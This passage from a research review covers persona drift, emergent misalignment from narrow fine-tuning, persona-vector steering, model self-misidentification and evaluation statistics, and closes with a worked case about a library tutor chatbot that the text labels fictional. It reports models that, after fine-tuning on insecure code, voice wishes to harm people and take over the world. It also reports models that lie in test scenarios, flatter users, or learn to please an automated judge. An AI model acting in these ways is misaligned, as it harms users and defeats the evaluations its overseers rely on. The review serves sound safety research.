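consistency with earlier replies = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), taking the minimum over all earlier replies i.

Because the score is a minimum, a reply scores zero if it contradicts even one earlier reply. The third measure is whether answers to questions about the persona still match the persona's description when those answers are inferred from the conversation so far.

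A model can score well on one of the first two measures and much worse on the other. In casual conversation, Llama 8B scored 0.99 for consistency with its earlier replies but only 0.62 for consistency with the prompt. It rarely contradicted itself, but it often played someone other than the person described. Gemma 2B scored 0.87 on the prompt measure and Mistral 7B scored 0.96, so the largest of the three models did worst, though Llama did best in the student role. These models come from different families, so neither ranking shows an effect of size.

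Abdulhai and colleagues then used the prompt measure as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% in the student role and 37.6% in the patient role. These gains were larger than those from fine-tuning on example conversations or from KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of good and bad replies. The abstract describes this as reducing inconsistency by over 55%, but the figures appear to be increases in consistency. If the casual score started at 0.62, a 58.5% increase would take it to about 0.98, and inconsistency would fall from 0.38 to 0.02.

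The gains may be somewhat inflated, because a language model acting as judge supplied both the reward and the final score, and a model can learn to produce whatever its judge scores highly. People also rated the trained model as more consistent, but they read only ten of its dialogues. The final test used new conversations with personas from the existing set, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar persona. Abdulhai and colleagues add that their reward may penalise reasonable changes, such as a patient improving in therapy.

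They found that consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. *OSPD* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the same general approach, on its own tests:

| Training | Consistency at 10 turns | At 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over many turns | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The three methods differ by only six points after 10 turns but by 23 after 60, so a short test would miss most of the difference. OSPD trains the model on conversations of up to 40 turns that the model wrote itself. These contain its own small lapses, which conversations from other sources would not, so it can learn to recover from them. A related method that trained on text from another source lost 16.5 points between 10 and 60 turns. These results support the view that feedback from a model's own replies contributes to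 drift, and that training can reduce it.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

A model's character can also change when its developer is trying to teach it something else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour broadly. This differs from drift within a conversation because the fine-tuned model starts every conversation with the altered character.

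Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

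A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in two training runs. The seven open models not listed, which have 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
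| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Larger models changed more. The correlation with size was 0.67 when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on insecure code and 0.90 when they used reckless medical advice. However, the trend for code depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and the size of one of them, GPT-4o, is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones were, if anything, less affected, though this could be due to chance. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice and found misaligned answers about 42% of the time at 32 billion parameters and 0–9% at 8 billion, but those two models also differed in their post-training.

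The two DeepSeek models are the same size, yet the assistant's score fell by 3.7 points on average and the base model's by 1.8. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that models which start out better aligned have more alignment to lose. Post-training can therefore matter a great deal even among the largest models.

The same fine-tuning often made models less truthful. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs with open models, compared with seven for the sentence test. A small model may therefore become less truthful without becoming broadly misaligned, as Llama 3.1 8B did in both of its runs.

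Stopping the training early often prevented the shift. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its character changed. In five of the seven affected runs, a copy saved partway through had learned at least 90% of the task with no significant misalignment. Early stopping never worked for medical advice, where the bad examples are much closer to the behaviour that the test measures. It was also less reliable on prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well on these prompts as the copy trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could miss the remaining misalignment.

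### A direction for hallucination

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to find such changes inside the network in 2025, using what they call persona vectors. As *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (2025) describes, the method starts from the name and a short description of a trait, and a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts. For hallucination, one prompt in a pair might tell the model to invent details and the other to admit what it doesn't know. The vector, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the difference between the average activations in the two groups of answers:

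v = average with the trait − average without it.

The Assistant Axis is a similar difference, but for a whole character instead of a single trait.

A developer can project a model's activations onto v to monitor the trait, or project training answers onto it before using them. If those answers lie further along the hallucination vector than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them should make the model hallucinate more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that activations can help predict the effects of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

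A developer can also use the vector to counter the trait in two ways. Inference-time steering subtracts the vector while the model writes. Preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. For example, suppose the training examples would push the activations three units towards hallucination. If the software already adds those three units, training does not need to change the parameters to produce that shift, and the shift disappears when the software stops adding the vector.

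In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on hallucination and on sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Subtracting the vector reduced both traits to below 6% in three unmodified models. The text mostly stayed coherent, except in the hallucination test on Llama 3.1 8B, where coherence fell to 40% at the strongest setting. Before the subtraction, the models showed the traits only 4–34% of the time, so this was a fairly easy test.

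Preventative steering was tested under harder conditions, because the training examples were designed to teach the trait and raised it to 89–100%. The table shows the results at the strongest setting for models trained on hallucinated answers. "Harmful requests" is the share of requests in HarmBench, a safety test, that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
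|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than how often they hallucinated. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, barely changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in refusals. That change mostly made the models safer, but steering Llama against sycophancy raised its rate of harmful responses from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

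Without steering, models fine-tuned on hallucinated answers gave harmful responses to 61–91% of requests, compared with 8–48% for models fine-tuned on sycophantic answers. Training a model to make things up apparently changed its character too, so hallucination and persona shifts can share a cause in the fine-tuning data.

### Models that claim to be another company's model

Some models hallucinate about their own identity, giving the wrong answer when asked who they are. In December 2024, Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reported that the model had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this "identity confusion" and lists other cases, such as Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin.

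Many models misidentify themselves when they have no system prompt. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, found that more than a third identified themselves as another model at least once (the post gives the number as both 36 and 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in one reply and implying that it was DeepSeek in another.

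When a model claimed to be another company's model, many observers took this as a sign that its developer had trained it on the other model's outputs. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that partly supports this. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed any that mentioned AI models or companies, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. OLMo-3 32B, an open base model, claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of responses after training on answers written by people and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.

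But a model can claim to be another model without being fine-tuned on that model's answers. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo-3 32B claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of responses, and training on the human answers raised this to 45.5%. Its pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, so a model that has learned to talk like an assistant may infer that it is the most famous one. The effect was generally stronger in models with more recent training text, which contains more writing by and about chatbots. In two families, the larger models also took on a teacher's name more readily than the smaller ones, though the researchers ran each condition only once.

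Writing style seems to account for part of the effect. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer, not who the writer was imitating*, complicates this. It trained students on text that one model wrote in another's style. The students learned the imitated style, but their claims still leaned towards the model that wrote the text.

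Fine-tuning can change which model a model claims to be without changing its values. After training on Claude's answers, Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude 40% of the time, but it kept its earlier positions on politically sensitive questions about China.

Developers can easily fix this by stating the model's name in the system prompt. They can also train the model to give its own name, and post-trained models were often more resistant in the experiment above. Kimi K3 seems to have been corrected quickly. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when researchers asked the model directly who it was on 17 July 2026, it said Claude in four of ten attempts. Three days later it said Kimi every time, which suggests to the researchers that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

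Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that current Claude and OpenAI models can identify their family without a system prompt, but need one to identify their version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own ability, so greater capability had not made their self-knowledge more accurate.

### Which identities models accept

A one-line instruction is usually enough to change a model's name. In the Kimi K3 study, researchers assigned other identities to seven models, and in 29 of 38 pairings the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. The effect of a new name on behaviour is less clear. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, lied in well over 60% of test scenarios with no system prompt and in 22% when told that it was Claude. But other assistant identities had a similar effect, and a prompt containing only the date cut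 the rate to 43%. Kimi K3 almost never lied under any name.

Other researchers tested in 2026 whether models prefer some identities to others. They gave 15 models detailed identity descriptions, which defined the model as, for example, its trained parameters or a lasting character, and asked them to rate switching to each alternative from −2 to +2. The trained parameters and the lasting character both averaged almost +0.6, while a self-contradictory description averaged −1.7. In a second experiment, 13 models rated a different set of identities. Models usually preferred to keep whichever coherent identity they started with.

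The researchers had expected newer models to be less flexible, and some results fit this. GPT-4 rated the contradictory identity −0.7, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave it the lowest possible rating. Claude Opus 4.6 also distinguished more sharply between coherent identities than Claude Opus 3 did. But Grok 4.1 Fast, also a recent model, was among the models most influenced by the identity it was given.

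These results don't show that larger models are less flexible, because developers don't publish the sizes of most of these models, and a newer model can be smaller than an older one. Newer models' training data also includes more text about AI systems, and developers increasingly train models to describe themselves in particular ways. GPT-4o, for example, was the most favourable to an identity that covers all its simultaneous copies, while GPT-5.2 never chose to keep that identity. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to suppress unhealthy personas caused the change.

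The ratings also come from a single question at the start of a conversation. A model that rates its assigned character highly may still drift from that character fifty turns later, after a distressed user has spent an hour treating the model as a friend.

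## Finding the cause in one deployed system: a worked case

The city library in this case is fictional, as are all its results, costs and conversations. It runs a chatbot that tutors visitors in local history. The chatbot uses an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its system prompt describes a patient AI tutor. It gets names and dates wrong, and in long conversations it starts acting like a chatty friend and claims to have grown up by the river. The library could buy a larger model, but its staff first want to find out what causes each problem.

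The staff collect 100 questions that visitors have asked, with answers from the archive, and 40 recorded conversations. They first test the current chatbot twice and compare the results, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In one set of Kaplan's tests, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that commercial providers seldom let users fix the model's random choices, so identical requests can produce different answers at different costs. A small gap between two systems may therefore be due to chance.

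### Six comparisons

The staff then make six comparisons, changing one thing at a time as far as they can.

| Comparison | Informative result | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes from one family | The larger model answers more questions correctly or stays in character longer | Limited capacity |
| Two trainings of one size | Wrong answers fall and correct answers barely change | Rewards for guessing |
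| With and without the right document | Correct answers rise sharply | A missing source, or a fact that the model stored but can't recall |
| Short and long answers | A larger share of claims is false in long answers | Accumulating errors, or too few reliable facts |
| Full history and one without the model's own claims | Errors or drift fall after the edit | Feedback within the conversation |
| Opening instruction given once and repeated | Drift falls | Fading influence of the instruction |

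Each result can mislead. Two sizes from one family may have had different training data. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the developers' papers don't make clear whether the smaller Llama and Qwen3 models were trained on the same full datasets as the largest ones. Its own family of five models has consistent training data, but the largest has only 3.9 billion parameters. So the library's comparison can show whether a particular larger model works better, but not how much of the improvement comes from size. The staff should also retry the small model's wrong answers with reasoning switched on, because Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

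When the staff compare two differently trained versions of a model, the reasoning setting can hide a difference between them. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model would decline resources and powers it didn't need. With reasoning on, it declined about 1 point less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference small enough to be chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. The library should test both settings, especially if it might later turn reasoning off to save money.

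For the document comparison, the staff should run the same questions twice, first with the right page inserted by hand and then with the search program finding it. The difference in errors shows how many come from the search. They also need cases where the answer is missing, since Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made models abstain less. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) offers a suitable design, with four versions of the context for each question. One supports the answer well, one supports it less well, one lacks it, and one has a plausible falsehood in its place. A model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the others. The last case is very hard because a model can detect the falsehood only if its memory or another passage contradicts it.

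Long answers contain more claims, so the staff should count errors per claim, not per answer. If that rate rises with length, the tests by Zhao and colleagues can help show whether earlier errors are causing later ones or the model is running out of reliable facts.

Deleting the model's earlier claims also shortens the conversation, so the staff should replace them with neutral text of equal length. Huang and colleagues used a more drastic version of this test. In 104 of 729 turns, they found that GPT-5.2 had carried over a problem from its earlier replies. For 96 of the 104, they replaced all its earlier replies with filler and generated a new reply, and none of the problems reappeared. That result probably overstates the effect, because they reran only turns with a known problem, and some of these problems might have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history. The filler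 was also so conspicuous that GPT-5.2 once apologised for its "unrelated garbage text". The library should replace only the suspect claims, and should also rerun the original conversations unchanged.

A reminder can improve a score without correcting drift. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange reminding models that they were AI assistants without aesthetic preferences. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly all the models, including some that had barely drifted. One test question asked for the model's favourite programming language, so the reminder partly gave away the answer. In a separate test of whether models followed formatting instructions, an exchange with the same structure but no identity content worked just as well. The library therefore needs to compare the reminder with a placebo message. It should also keep the topics the same, because Lu and colleagues found that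 drift depends heavily on the topic.

### The factual half

The staff ask four systems the 100 questions. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and belongs to the same family as the small one. Each system's score is the number of correct answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
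|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 | −70 |
| Larger model | 70 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 43 | −11 |
| Small model trained to abstain | 48 | 12 | 40 | 23% | 36 | 12 |
| Small model with retrieval | 85 | 8 | 7 | 53% | 77 | 61 |

The larger model answers 20 more questions correctly, so capacity seems to be part of the problem. It also makes 13 fewer false statements, yet its hallucination rate is higher because it guesses on nearly all the questions it can't answer. Training the small model to abstain removes 28 wrong answers and loses only two correct ones, which suggests most of the guessing was avoidable at the current size. Retrieval removes 32 wrong answers and adds 35 correct ones, so the archive contained many answers that the model wasn't giving.

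These reductions of 13, 28 and 32 add up to 73, although the small model gave only 40 wrong answers. They overlap because a false statement of this kind requires both a gap in the model's knowledge and a guess, and removing either one prevents it. So we can't assign each of the 40 errors to a single cause, but we can compare how many errors each remedy removes.

The choice between the larger model and abstention training depends on λ. The larger model wins by 43 to 36 at λ = 1 and loses by −11 to 12 at λ = 3. They tie when

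70 − 27λ = 48 − 12λ,

which gives λ = 22/15, or about 1.5. By the threshold rule, this corresponds to answering only when the model is about 60% sure. The larger model might suit a history quiz, while a tutor that supplies dates for memorial plaques should abstain more. At λ = 3, the larger model scores worse than a program that declines every question.

Retrieval scores highest at every λ because it gives the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. That holds only for questions the archive covers. Suppose the staff check the eight remaining errors and find that the search missed the right page in six of them. Better search or abstention training would then be a more promising next step than a larger model.

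### How many questions are enough

A different set of 100 questions would give different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample of all the questions that users might ask. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is then

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the larger model's 70%, this is 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

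Miller recommends comparing two systems by subtracting their scores question by question. Questions that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, so pairing removes some of the shared variation. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the larger model's 7-point lead at λ = 1 has an interval from −9 to 23, and the abstaining model's 23-point lead at λ = 3 has an interval from −8 to 54. Both intervals include zero, so the library has not established either ranking. Retrieval's smallest lead in the table is 34 points, with an interval from 13 to 55 even without pairing.

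The number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = 2.8² × v/δ²,

where v is the variance of the differences between the two systems' scores on each question. With the same correlation, the library would need about 1,040 questions to detect the 7-point gap and about 370 to detect the 23-point gap.

Asking each question several times also helps. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repetition can't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of questions. Ten questions about the same bridge provide less information than ten about unrelated subjects. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

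Making six comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of the six changes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 5% divided by six, the next below 5% divided by five, and so on until one fails.

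### Errors by an automated judge

People can grade a few hundred short answers, but repeated runs with 1,000 questions usually require a language model as judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for its mistakes. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones, the true accuracy θ follows from the share p that it accepts:

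θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge marks 90% of correct answers as correct (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of wrong answers as wrong (q₀ = 0.7). The small model's true accuracy of 50% would then appear as 60%, and the larger model's 70% as 72%, so a 20-point improvement would look like 12 points. To estimate q₁ and q₀, people have to label some of the answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with these error rates, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test questions.

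The correction can fail if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

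Kaplan found that the judge contributed only 2–16% of the random variation in comparisons, and argues that its biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. Fiedler's example shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when they differ. For instance, a larger model might write more convincing wrong answers, and the judge might accept more of them. The library should therefore label a sample of answers from each system.

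### Reliability apart from capability

The staff can't tell from average accuracy whether two visitors who ask the same question will get the same answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency separately from capability. They tested 15 models as agents on general research tasks and simulated customer service, and ran each task five times. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, how well a model predicts its own failures, and safety.

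For a task that a model completes in a share p of its runs, their consistency score is

(2p − 1)².

A model scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five runs. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

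The evidence about size is limited because the developers don't publish parameter counts for these models. The formula also gives consistent failure the maximum score, which may favour weak models. With only five runs, random success and failure would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model with 100% accuracy would also be reliable, but that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Suppose two tutors both average 70% on 100 questions. One always fails on the same 30, so the staff can add documents on those subjects. The other fails on a different 30 each time, which makes its errors harder to anticipate. The library should therefore ask every question at least five times, in several wordings, and report consistency alongside accuracy.

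### What the remedies cost

Suppose the current model costs $1 per 1,000 questions and the larger one costs $8. Retrieval costs $2 per 1,000 questions, plus $10,000 to set up. Abstention training costs $5,000 once and does not change the running cost. The table shows the first year's extra cost and benefit for a library that receives 100,000 questions, assuming the test results hold.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Wrong answers avoided | Change in correct answers |
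|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | $700 | 13,000 | +20,000 |
| Abstention training | $5,000 | 28,000 | −2,000 |
| Retrieval | $10,100 | 32,000 | +35,000 |

The larger model is good value if the library has little money to spend. Retrieval costs $9,400 more but avoids another 19,000 wrong answers, which is about 50 cents for each one avoided. That is worth paying if staff spend several minutes correcting each mistake. Retrieval also becomes cheaper than the larger model after about 1.7 million questions.

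### The identity half

For the identity test, the staff use the 40 recorded conversations, each with at least one claim by the tutor about a human past. As in Ding and colleagues' study, they ask the test question in a copy of each conversation, so that one test can't affect another. They make the copy at turn 20 and ask about summers in the town in 1950. They label a reply "out of character" if the tutor claims human memories, and "disconnected" if it stays in character but no longer follows the conversation.

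The staff prepare five versions of every conversation and score them the same way as the factual answers, counting in-character replies as correct and out-of-character replies as wrong.

| Version | In character | Out of character | Lost the thread | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 15 | 24 | 1 | −9 | −57 |
| Tutor's claims about itself replaced | 26 | 10 | 4 | 16 | −4 |
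| Other sentences by the tutor replaced | 15 | 23 | 2 | −8 | −54 |
| Opening instruction repeated | 21 | 18 | 1 | 3 | −33 |
| Unrelated message of equal length added | 16 | 23 | 1 | −7 | −53 |

Replacing the tutor's claims about itself cuts out-of-character replies from 24 to 10, while replacing other sentences makes almost no difference. This suggests that the invented biography feeds back into later replies, and that neither the length of the conversation nor the editing itself explains the drop. Repeating the instruction has a smaller effect.

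Suppose the edit brings the tutor back into character in 16 conversations and takes it out of character in two. The reduction in drift is then 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 53. If the repeated instruction helps in nine conversations and hurts in three, the reduction is 15 points, with an interval from −1 to 31. The staff then have good evidence that the edit reduces drift, but not that the repeated instruction does.

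Kaplan estimates that the smallest change a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. For the repeated instruction, that is about 23 points, and the library would need roughly 100 conversations to detect a 15-point effect. Kaplan's tests could detect changes of about 3 to 11 points with 30 questions, each in six wordings, because those scores varied less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used 200 conversations per condition. With only 200 replies in total, the library can have people grade them without knowing which version produced each one.

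The edit doesn't explain why the tutor first claimed a childhood, or why ten replies were still out of character. The visitors' messages remained in the history, and their childhood stories may have led the tutor into the role. To test the missing-source explanation, the staff could start new conversations with a persona description that says the tutor has no childhood. To test size, they could give the larger model the same 40 histories and also have it hold conversations from the start.

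In daily use, the library could have software remove the tutor's claims about itself from the history, or state in the system prompt that the tutor has no human past. It could also repeat the opening instruction every few turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found no overall advantage in waiting until drift appears, so a fixed schedule would be enough. If one out-of-character reply does as much harm as three good replies do good, none of the versions tested scores above zero. In that case, the library would do better to start a new conversation before turn 20 until it finds a better fix.
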